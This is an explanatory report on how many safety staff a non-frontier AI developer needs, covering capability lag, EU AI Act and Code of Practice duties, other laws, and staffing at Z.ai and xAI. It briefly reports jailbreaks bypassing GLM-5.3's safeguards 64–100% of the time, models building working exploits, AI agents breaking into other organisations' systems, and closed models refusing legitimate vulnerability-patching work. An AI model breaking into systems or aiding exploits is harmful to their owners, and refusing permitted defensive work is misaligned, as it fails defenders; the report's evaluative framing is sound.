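# How Much Safety Staffing Is Enough for a Non-Frontier AI Developer

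## What a non-frontier developer is and what its safety staff do

A general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into many products. The usual examples are the language models behind chatbots and coding agents. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the most capable ones, called frontier models. A non-frontier developer is an organisation that trains less capable general-purpose models or substantially modifies someone else's. These developers range from university consortia to companies worth tens of billions of dollars, and they typically have far fewer people to assign to safety than the largest laboratories. How many they need depends partly on what "enough" means, and people who argue about the number often define it differently.

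The boundary of the frontier is a matter of convention. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) compares two ways of setting it by training compute, which developers measure in FLOP (single arithmetic operations by a computer). The first is a fixed threshold, such as the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU AI Act applies its stricter tier of duties. The second is a relative threshold that includes every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. The number of models above the fixed threshold grows every year, from about 30 public models by April 2025 to a median forecast of 165 by the end of 2028, while the relative threshold includes a steady 14 to 16 models a year. A developer can therefore be well behind the leaders and still exceed a fixed legal threshold. Here, "non-frontier" means behind in capability, regardless of training compute.

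### Four kinds of developer

A commercial challenger sells models and services in competition with the leaders. The French company Mistral is the obvious European example. It raised €3 billion in 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Mistral trained its newest model, the trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4, from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia processors in its own data centres.

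An open-weight laboratory publishes its models' weights, the trained parameters, so that anyone can download and run them. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) puts Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu in this group. Zhipu, which trades as Z.ai outside China, released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It is not a large business for the field. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a test report on the previous model by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives the company's 2025 revenue as $105 million. Mistral publishes weights too, so the labels overlap.

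Another kind of developer is the publicly funded national or regional institute. The Swiss AI Initiative, a collaboration between the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the supercomputing centre CSCS, publishes the weights, training data and code of its Apertus models, which have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* (Ibrahim, 2026) reported that Apertus had passed four million downloads a year after launch but remained weak on key tasks.

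Other companies fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on their own data. Mistral sells them a product for this, called Forge. One well-documented example from outside business is the version of Apertus that the Swiss AI Initiative announced in March 2026, fine-tuned for in-house translation in the canton of Ticino. Fine-tuners do little of the original training, but they can undo some of the original safety work, because further training can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

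### Why being behind does not mean being harmless

The best non-frontier models are close behind the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when the weights were released, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures cover only public models, and the leading laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

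In cybersecurity the estimates are longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a data analysis published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet public, so the two figures describe different models as well as different skills. The UK government's AI Security Institute had found a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The evidence is mixed on whether open models lag more in hacking than in other areas. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average general lag of four months for early 2026, which is consistent with a longer lag in hacking, but CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. Its overall ability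 was like that of a closed model from December 2025, while its hacking ability was like that of one from February 2026.

For safety, though, a model's absolute capabilities matter more than its lag behind the frontier. AISI tested GLM-5.2 on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a leading closed model of November 2025. Epoch AI reported that by October GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each.

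The developer of a closed model can ban accounts, monitor and filter use, and withdraw the model, which limits the help a criminal can get from it even if it is stronger. Once a model's weights are published, the developer loses these controls. Users can strip out the trained safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. The safeguards on the models in question were also patchy to begin with. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit, which is code that uses a security flaw. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which sells a competing closed model, so their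 comparison with Claude deserves some caution. Their finding about GLM-5.3 itself is consistent with CAISI's results for GLM-5.2.

These results concern the best models in the group. Most non-frontier developers build nothing close to Kimi or GLM, and some build a different kind of system, such as a translation model for a Swiss canton. But slower developers are advancing too. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from a year earlier or less.

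### What counts as safety work

"Safety team" covers several jobs that have little in common day to day.

| Job | What a person in it produces |
|---|---|
| Product safety | Training examples that teach the model to decline harmful requests; filters on what goes in and out; decisions to suspend abusive accounts |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Test results, and a written judgement on whether the model could give serious help with, for example, a cyberattack or a biological weapon |
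| Security of the weights | Access controls, logs and break-in tests that stop outsiders and unauthorised staff from copying the trained parameters |
| Documentation and legal compliance | Technical documentation, a record of the training data, answers to regulators and customers |
| Incident response | An on-call rota, a decision on each report of harm, a fix, and notice to whoever has to hear of it |
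| Forward-looking safety research | Methods and findings that bear on later models, such as tests for deception or ways to read a network's inner workings |

Dangerous-capability evaluation is probably the least familiar of these, and CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 illustrates it. One test uses 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model receives a vulnerable copy of the engine and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Another test gives the model 30 malicious requests, first plainly and then wrapped in the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks (phrasings meant to get round a refusal). Before trusting any of its results, CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to rule out a faulty set-up. Someone also has to decide whether the tests were the right ones, whether the results reflect the model's full ability, and what the score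 means for the release.

A developer can have plenty of staff in one row of the table and none in another, so a single headcount for "safety" is not very informative. GLM-5.2 may be an example. Its refusals of openly malicious requests suggest that somebody at Z.ai had done product safety work, but CAISI found that the company had reported no results of its own on hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. Two months later Z.ai did more for GLM-5.3, publishing scores on two hacking benchmarks and holding back the weights for two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

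Publishing weights also changes the mix of safety jobs. Product safety staff can't monitor or ban people who run their own copies of the model, and incident responders can only issue a warning and fix the next version. The safety work for those copies therefore has to happen before release. Mistral opened a preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and spent the about three weeks before publishing the weights on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model do harm) with security companies, vetted partners and state authorities. The download followed on 29 October, as Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) reported. Mistral and Z.ai also serve their models over the internet, so they need monitoring staff as well.

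### Fixed costs and per-release costs

Capability tests, red-teaming and documentation are per-release costs, because a developer repeats them for every model. The on-call rota, server security, the software that runs the tests, legal advice and the upkeep of a safety policy are fixed costs, which a developer pays even in a year with no release.

Fixed safety work takes a larger share of a small organisation's staff because the amount of work hardly depends on the organisation's size. A company of 40 people and a company of 4,000 both need someone to answer an urgent report at three in the morning. In an invented example, the fixed work needs 4 full-time equivalents (FTE, the work of one person employed full time for a year) and each major release needs six person-months, or 0.5 FTE. With two releases a year, the total is 5 FTE, which is a tenth of the staff at a developer of 50 people. A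 developer of 2,000 could employ ten times as many safety people and use only 2.5% of its staff.

The work each release requires does not shrink with the payroll either. Testing a model's hacking ability takes about the same effort whoever built it. A small developer can control how often it does this work, which depends largely on what it counts as a release. In June 2026 the Swiss AI Initiative published Apertus Mini, a set of 16 small models. Sixteen full rounds of testing would overwhelm any small team, but one round on the most capable model might be enough. Mistral plans a family of specialised models built on Mistral Large 4 and will face the same choice with a far more capable base. A specialised version could be better at something dangerous than the model that was tested.

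The other way to need less safety staffing is to build something less ambitious. Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Frugal AI Framework for India* that public developers should fix the task first and then choose the smallest model that does it, partly because smaller and better-scoped systems are often easier to govern. They concede that this is not always true. It does seem true for dangerous capabilities, at least when the narrower model actually lacks them, because there is then less to test and guard.

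### Three meanings of "enough"

By a legal standard, a safety team is large enough if it can carry out the developer's legal duties on time. Those duties vary with the country and the model.

Safety staffing can be enough in the sense that it protects the developer's own business. The sensible rule is then to keep hiring until the next person costs more than the losses they would prevent, including lost customers, lawsuits, stolen model weights and reputational damage. For a public institute, the equivalent losses are its funding and its standing.

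Staffing can also be judged enough by counting harm to people outside the developer. The rule is the same, but the sum now includes everybody's losses, which can make the answer much larger. Suppose a developer worth €200 million has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of its model contributing to €10 billion of damage, and a new evaluator who costs €200,000 a year would halve that chance. The developer cannot lose more than it is worth, even if a court holds it liable for everything, so the evaluator saves it an expected €100,000 a year, which is less than the evaluator costs. Counting everyone's losses, the expected saving is €5 million a year. The probabilities are made up, and nobody has good ones, but the gap comes from the cap on what the developer can lose and would remain under most changes to the numbers.

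That cap matters less for a company like Z.ai, whose shares were worth about $65 billion in July 2026 by CAISI's figures. For such a company, the bigger problem is that harm is hard to trace. If a criminal used a downloaded copy of its model to build a browser attack like the one Epoch AI's researchers built, the victims would probably never learn which model was used, so the developer wouldn't lose a lawsuit or any customers.

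Outsiders also benefit from these models. AISI lists private hosting, adaptation to particular tasks and some kinds of safety research among the benefits of open weights. Mistral argues that refusals do harm too. It says several leading closed models score near zero on a test of reproducing and patching a real vulnerability because they refuse to try, and defenders need that work done. Mistral has a commercial interest here, but the point is fair. It is a stronger argument against blunt refusals than against safety staff, because it takes skilled people to work out which capabilities help defenders more than attackers. But with a weak model, protecting the business can take more people than protecting the public. For example, a developer whose chatbot embarrasses a bank may lose the contract even though nobody else is hurt.

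## Finding out which legal duties apply

A developer needs to know which legal duties it has before it can tell whether its staff can meet them on time. In the European Union, most of these duties come from the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models. The chapter covers any developer that supplies such a model in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, wherever the developer has its offices and whether or not it charges. Uploading the weights to a public download site, selling access over the internet, or putting a chatbot in an app store all count as supplying a model.

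The Act left several of its boundaries vague, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) put numbers on them. The guidelines do not bind developers, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently. But only the Commission enforces this chapter, through its AI Office, and it will follow its own reading.

Partners in a joint project first have to work out which of them is the "provider", who bears the legal duties. In the Commission's view, this is usually the coordinator of a consortium and sometimes the consortium itself. The institutions behind a model like Apertus therefore need to decide early whose staff will carry out those duties.

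### Is the model general-purpose?

The Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text or speech, or turn a written prompt into images or video. That is roughly the compute needed to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. The test is only indicative. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP falls outside the rules because it can do only one narrow job, and an unusually versatile model below the threshold could fall inside them.

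For an ordinary language model, a standard estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The 70-billion-parameter Apertus model was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This is well above the threshold for a general-purpose model but more than a third below the 10^25 FLOP at which the stricter tier begins.

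Every provider of a general-purpose model starts with the same four duties. It must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build products on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice also promise to keep the documentation current, store old versions for ten years, and normally answer product builders' requests within 14 days. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

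The guidelines treat everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as the same model. Mistral would therefore keep one set of documentation up to date for the specialised family it plans to build on Mistral Large 4, instead of writing a new set for each version. The family could still need more than one round of safety tests. In the stricter tier, a developer that follows the Code has to finish a new assessment before it releases a change that materially undermines its earlier safety case, such as a large gain in hacking ability.

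### Does it fall in the stricter tier?

The Act's stricter tier covers models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP meets this test. That much compute is no longer unusual. If each of Mistral's 3,800 processors did 10^15 useful operations per second, a plausible rate for a recent chip, the cluster would pass 10^25 FLOP in about 30 days.

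A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. Developers plan their compute before a large training run, so the deadline can come before the training has finished or even started. The notification is short and consists of a compute estimate to two significant figures and an explanation of how the developer arrived at it. Developers that expect to stay below the threshold must still keep counting their compute, because later training adds to the total.

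Article 55 of the Act adds four duties in this tier. The provider must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests; assess and reduce systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and protect the model and its hardware from intruders.

A provider whose model is large but not very capable may be able to get the extra duties lifted. When it notifies the Commission, it can use actual or forecast benchmark results to argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the duties apply while the Commission decides. Pointing to good safeguards does not help, because the Commission regards safeguards as part of what the duties are for. If the argument succeeds, the extra duties stop, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

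For a non-frontier developer, this could be the most valuable few weeks of legal and technical work in the process. The Commission says the level that counts as "most advanced" will rise over time, which favours developers falling behind. It has not said how far behind a model must be to fall below that level. Moonshot AI would probably struggle to make the case for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about three months behind the best closed models. A developer would have a much better case if its training run used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and its model scored like a frontier model from two years ago.

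The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model above it. Staying at 9 × 10^24 FLOP therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid designation, especially if it is efficient and has many users. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation.

In a statement published with the final text of the Code, the drafting chairs wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would be in this tier. They warned that the compute threshold might soon capture hundreds of models and urged the Commission to update it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, so a developer near the threshold should check the current figure before committing to a training run.

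### Is the licence free and open?

Releasing a model under an open licence exempts its provider from some duties, but only if the model is below the systemic-risk tier. The provider does not have to give technical documentation to regulators or to developers who build products with the model, and a provider outside the EU does not have to appoint a representative there. Providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, because publishing weights reveals little about the data behind them.

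Many models that people call "open" would fail the Commission's test. Anyone must be able to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The developer must also publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. A licence fails if it bans commercial use or requires large companies to buy a separate licence. It may include narrow safety restrictions if they are proportionate and do not discriminate.

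Making money from the model can also end the exemption. The Commission's examples include charging for commercial use while letting academics use the model for free, and offering the model only on the developer's own paid or advertising-funded site. The word "only" seems to matter. A laboratory that sells hosted access to a model is in a better position if anyone can also download the model for free, although a cautious lawyer would want to review the whole arrangement.

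### Did the developer train it or modify someone else's?

A company that fine-tunes another developer's model becomes the provider of a new model only if it changes the original significantly. The Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original's training compute, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP otherwise.

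Very few fine-tuners use close to a third of the original model's training compute. For Apertus, that would mean training on roughly another 5 trillion tokens, far more text than a translation tool for the canton of Ticino could plausibly need. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the test at present.

A fine-tuner that does cross the threshold has to document only its changes and the data it added. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the new one is too. The fine-tuner then has to notify the Commission and meet all the duties of the stricter tier, even though its staff may never have run a dangerous-capability evaluation.

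Compute is a poor measure of danger because removing a model's refusals takes only a tiny fraction of the original training compute. A company could publish a version with no working safeguards and stay well below one third. The Commission's underlying principle also refers to a significant change in systemic risk, which the Commission could perhaps use against such a company, so it would be unwise to rely on the one-third rule as a complete defence.

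Developers that run products on their models have separate duties for those products. For example, chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and services that generate text, images, audio or video must mark their output in a machine-readable way. These duties also apply to small fine-tuners.

### What the Code requires of a safety team

The Code's Safety and Security chapter is the nearest thing in EU rules to a staffing standard, but it covers only systemic-risk models. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted it for the Commission as independent experts (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). Zacherl, one of the vice-chairs, reproduces the final wording on an unofficial website (*Code of Practice*, 2025).

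The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets no headcount. Measure 8.2 commits a signatory's management to oversee the allocation of people, money, information and computing power "appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models". The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing those risks. Under this wording, resources depend on the model's risks, so a developer with 60 employees and a model that can attack corporate networks could not defend a one-person safety team by saying it is a small company.

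Appendix 3.4 sets more specific requirements for evaluation teams. A team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular risk. The Code's suggested qualifications are a doctorate, recognised publications, experience designing a widely used evaluation, three years' work in the field, or an equivalent. The team also needs enough computing power, engineering support and access to the model, including a version with as few safeguards as possible. It must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could, so running a standard benchmark once is not enough.

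Every signatory in this tier has to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. Few people know both virology and network intrusion, but one good evaluation engineer could work on all four risks with a different specialist for each. The appendix doesn't require the specialists to be employees.

Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. This is the elapsed time for designing, running, debugging and analysing the tests, not the amount of labour. Four evaluations in sequence would take 80 business days, or about four months. A developer that wants to release sooner has to run them in parallel, which requires more people at once.

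The developer normally also has to bring in independent evaluators. It can go without them if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model is safe enough to release.

Responsibility for risk has to reach the top of the company. Under Measure 8.1, a signatory can satisfy the Code by having a board committee oversee risk, making the executives who run research and products responsible for the risks they create, and appointing another executive to monitor those risks. That executive must not also run research or products. Someone, usually in internal audit, has to assure the board that the system works. These are mostly part-time jobs, but they prevent a company from giving its head of research all the responsibility for safety.

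The incident deadlines are harder for a small team to meet. If a model contributes to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the developer must submit a first report within two days of learning of the model's role. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Weekends presumably count, since the Code uses "business days" elsewhere but not here. A company whose only incident specialist has just left for a two-week holiday could miss every deadline except the 15-day one.

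### Where the Code is lighter

The Code's security chapter exempts a model from all its security measures if the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. Someone who wants to misuse the weaker model gains little by stealing it when a better one is free. Now that Kimi K3.1 Pro is available, the exemption should cover many closed models from smaller companies. The Act's own cybersecurity duty still applies, and a company would want to protect its trade secrets and customer data anyway.

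Another reduction applies to what the Code calls a "similarly safe or safer model". The developer compares the new model with a reference model that has been through a full assessment or was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. The new model must score no higher than the reference model, apart from negligible differences, on quick tests of general and dangerous capabilities. It must also not introduce a materially different way of causing harm, and the developer must have no other reason to think it is riskier.

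If the comparison holds for a given risk, the developer can skip the independent evaluation of that risk. If the comparison holds for every risk, the developer can also skip the routine six-monthly update of its report to the AI Office. It still has to identify the risks and run the quick tests. If the reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another one or do the work it skipped.

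This suits a developer that releases many small variants. It is less useful for one that is catching up, because each new flagship is supposed to be more capable than the last. Using a competitor's model as the reference is also difficult, because the developer would need all the information required for a full assessment of that model, and published weights alone are unlikely to provide it.

Small companies get some relief whatever their model can do. They can give the AI Office less detailed reports where their size makes this necessary. One board member can replace the oversight committee, and the board itself can periodically review the safety system instead of relying on internal audit. They still need at least one executive to support and monitor risk management. The wording for small companies does not repeat the ban on that executive also running research, but combining the jobs would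 defeat most of the purpose of having a separate executive for risk. The AI Office may also help them find and work with outside evaluators.

This relief covers small and medium-sized enterprises, which in EU law have fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover or assets, and also small mid-caps. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes small mid-caps as companies with fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Only one of the financial limits has to be met, so a start-up with 300 staff, €40 million in sales and €1 billion of investors' money in the bank could qualify. A small public institute might not, because the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise generally excludes bodies in which the state controls 25% or more.

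None of the relief reduces the number of risks a small company must assess or extends its deadlines for reporting incidents. The company mainly has less reporting and governance work, while the technical work stays much the same.

### Who has signed and what the AI Office has done

The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, had about two dozen names, including Mistral, Aleph Alpha, Cohere and IBM, along with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and none of the large Chinese laboratories was on the list. A developer that has not signed has the same legal duties and must show that it meets them in some other way.

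Signing does not prove compliance either. The Act formally presumes compliance only when a developer follows an official European standard, and the Commission had not yet requested one for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep up to date.

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce the rules on models. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes, restrict access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The higher figure is the limit, so the maximum fine can be a larger share of a small company's revenue. For Z.ai, which had revenue of $105 million in 2025, 3% would be about $3 million, so the limit would be €15 million, well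 over a tenth of its revenue.

The AI Office began using these powers quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. The requests showed that the Office expected providers to have already checked which tier they were in, drafted their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. The Office also asked providers of systemic-risk models about their Article 55 duties.

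*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, reports that the Commission confirmed on 1 September that more than 30 providers had received requests. It describes one line of inquiry into the safety of the most advanced models and another into copyright and transparency. The second focused on companies that had stayed out of the Office's voluntary talks or had not published a summary of their training content. If this is right, a smaller developer is more likely to be asked first about missing paperwork than about its biology tests, and not engaging with the Office is a poor way to avoid its attention.

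The best-documented safety inquiries involve frontier companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that the EU AI Office questioned the two companies about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The companies had volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient. A Commission spokesperson had already warned in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The public steps so far are questions and warnings, with no reported fine or recall.

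The Office is short of staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and the Code's chairs had called for 100 in its safety unit. The Office probably can't test every model in depth, but it can much more easily send a letter to 30 companies, and each company then needs someone who can answer it accurately by the deadline.

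### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Its best-known effect is to delay the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Most of those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

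The delay does not cover general-purpose models. A developer that also sells a high-risk product has more time to bring the product into compliance, but its model duties are already enforceable. The amendments also extended the Act's lighter treatment to small mid-caps and put the AI Office in sole charge of AI systems that a company builds on its own model. A challenger with its own chatbot will therefore deal mainly with one AI regulator for both the model and the chatbot, which should save some legal work.

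### Rules outside the EU

Most non-frontier developers are below the thresholds in the main American and Korean laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU figure. These developers must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, must also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

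New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely resembles the Californian law and focuses on the same large companies, but it allows only 72 hours to report a safety incident. A large company subject to both laws would do best to staff for the shorter deadline.

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. Its rules on risk management and incident monitoring also cover only models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP that meet further conditions. Smaller developers are more likely to fall under its labelling rules for generative AI, and large foreign providers must have a representative in Korea. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

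China's rules, by contrast, apply to services offered to the public and have no compute threshold. The *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, which a Chinese standards committee issued in February 2024, require a provider to have monitoring staff in numbers that match the scale of its service. Their work includes following government policy and analysing complaints. The document gives no ratio of staff to users, so a provider has to justify its own. It also bars the same person from both labelling and checking training data within one task, so each task needs at least two people. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, succeeded the document in November 2025, and providers should take the exact wording from it.

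The Chinese rule is unusual in making headcount itself a legal matter, but it concerns mostly content moderation.

### Matching duties to roles

The table assigns each duty to a role. The Code specifies some of the governance roles, and the other assignments are a matter of judgement. One person can hold several roles unless the rules or common sense require different people.

| Duty | Which developers have it | Role that carries it out |
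|---|---|---|
| Count training compute; notify the Commission within two weeks | All keep count; those that reach 10^25 FLOP notify | Head of training, with a lawyer |
| Keep technical documentation and inform product builders | EU general-purpose providers, except qualifying open models below the systemic-risk tier | Documentation lead |
| Maintain a copyright policy and publish a training-content summary | All EU general-purpose providers | Copyright lawyer, with a data engineer |
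| Act as contact for the AI Office and answer its requests | All EU general-purpose providers; those outside the EU usually also need a representative | Compliance lead |
| Label AI output and disclose chatbots | Developers that run such products in the EU or South Korea | Product engineer |
| Evaluate dangerous capabilities | EU systemic-risk providers | Evaluation engineer and a specialist in each risk |
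| Write and update the safety framework and the report to the AI Office | EU systemic-risk providers; California requires a framework from large frontier developers | Head of safety |
| Monitor the company's own risk management | EU systemic-risk providers that follow the Code | An executive who does not run research or products |
| Oversee risk and check that the system works | EU systemic-risk providers that follow the Code | Board committee and internal audit; in a small company, a board member and the full board |
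| Secure the weights and hardware | EU systemic-risk providers; the Code exempts models weaker than an open one | Security lead |
| Monitor use and report serious incidents | EU systemic-risk providers; California and New York have their own incident rules | Incident lead and a trained deputy |
| Monitor generated content and complaints | Public generative-AI services in China | Monitoring staff, in proportion to the service |

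## What comparable developers employ

Staffing at similar developers could help determine how many people these roles need, but few figures are available. Z.ai seems to be the only developer behind the frontier that has published a figure for its own safety staff. Most of the other numbers come from former employees, a newspaper columnist, or counts of names on websites.

### Z.ai's "10+"

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, sends large AI companies a questionnaire for the safety ratings it publishes twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) contains the latest answers. The Institute asked companies to name each team that works mainly on technical safety research, say whether it deals with immediate product safety or forward-looking research, and estimate the team's technical staff in full-time equivalents. Only researchers and research engineers counted,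 and each person counted once, under their main team.

Z.ai named one team, a "Safety Center" with "10+" technical FTEs. It said the team works on immediate product safety, including jailbreak prevention and safety classifiers (models that flag harmful text). It listed no team for forward-looking research.

Z.ai supplied the "10+" figure itself, and it is only a minimum, so the real number could be 11 or 40. The figure also predates GLM-5.3, because the Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, and the team may have grown since then. Z.ai's other answers suggest that its safety work is broader than the team's description. For example, it reported a round-the-clock incident roster and some tests of whether fine-tuning could bring out deceptive or autonomous behaviour. Either the Safety Center does more than product safety or people elsewhere in the company do the rest.

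This is still the best available comparison for a commercial challenger, but that doesn't make ten a safe target, given the gaps CAISI found in GLM-5.2's safeguards.

The other companies that replied gave no numbers. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects under two leaders, Anthropic listed four research groups, Meta named two teams, and Google DeepMind apparently left the question blank. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not return the questionnaire, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI had completed the previous questionnaire, for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

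### Developers with no public figure

There seems to be no public count of safety staff for Mistral, Cohere, DeepSeek, Moonshot, the Korean internet company Naver or the Emirati group G42. The same is true of the public institutes behind models like Apertus, where researchers probably fit much of the safety work around other projects.

These developers may still have safety staff. Mistral must have used some of its own employees to red-team Mistral Large 4, even though outsiders did part of the testing. It has also signed the Code of Practice, which sets requirements for evaluation teams. But outsiders can't tell even roughly how many safety staff Mistral has.

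Job advertisements show which skills a company thinks it lacks, and sometimes whom the new person would report to, but not whether the company hired anyone. In early 2026 xAI advertised several safety jobs, including one building models to detect abuse, spam and child-safety violations and one managing its response to law enforcement, but in July the Future of Life Institute reported no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. An advertisement for a head of safety evaluations may mean that the job is vacant, so anyone judging a developer from its careers page should ask who already holds the jobs.

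### How xAI lost its safety staff

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the best-documented example of a very small safety team. It is larger and richer than most non-frontier developers, but former employees described it as stuck trying to catch up with OpenAI, so the comparison is reasonable. The company is now part of SpaceX and goes by SpaceXAI, with another change of name planned, according to Constantin (2026), in *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*.

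For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three members, according to two people who spoke to Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin for the Washington Post investigation *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. The team was responsible for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. Similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of members.

A former engineer, Devin Kim, alleges in a lawsuit that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety problems to its leaders (Bloomberg, *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026). In early December, three of the senior employees in charge of product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced that they were leaving.

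That month xAI built its image-editing tools into X, Musk's social network. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate estimated that the tools produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. Regulators in California, Britain and the EU opened investigations.

More people left in February 2026, including Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety (Nolan, 2026, *X-odus*). *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026) cites a former employee who said the company had let its safety team go and that little safety review remained beyond basic filters for things like child abuse material. The organisation chart that Musk published that week had four product areas and no safety team. Senior safety staff had begun leaving at least two months earlier, and the former employee did not say exactly when the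 rest of the team went.

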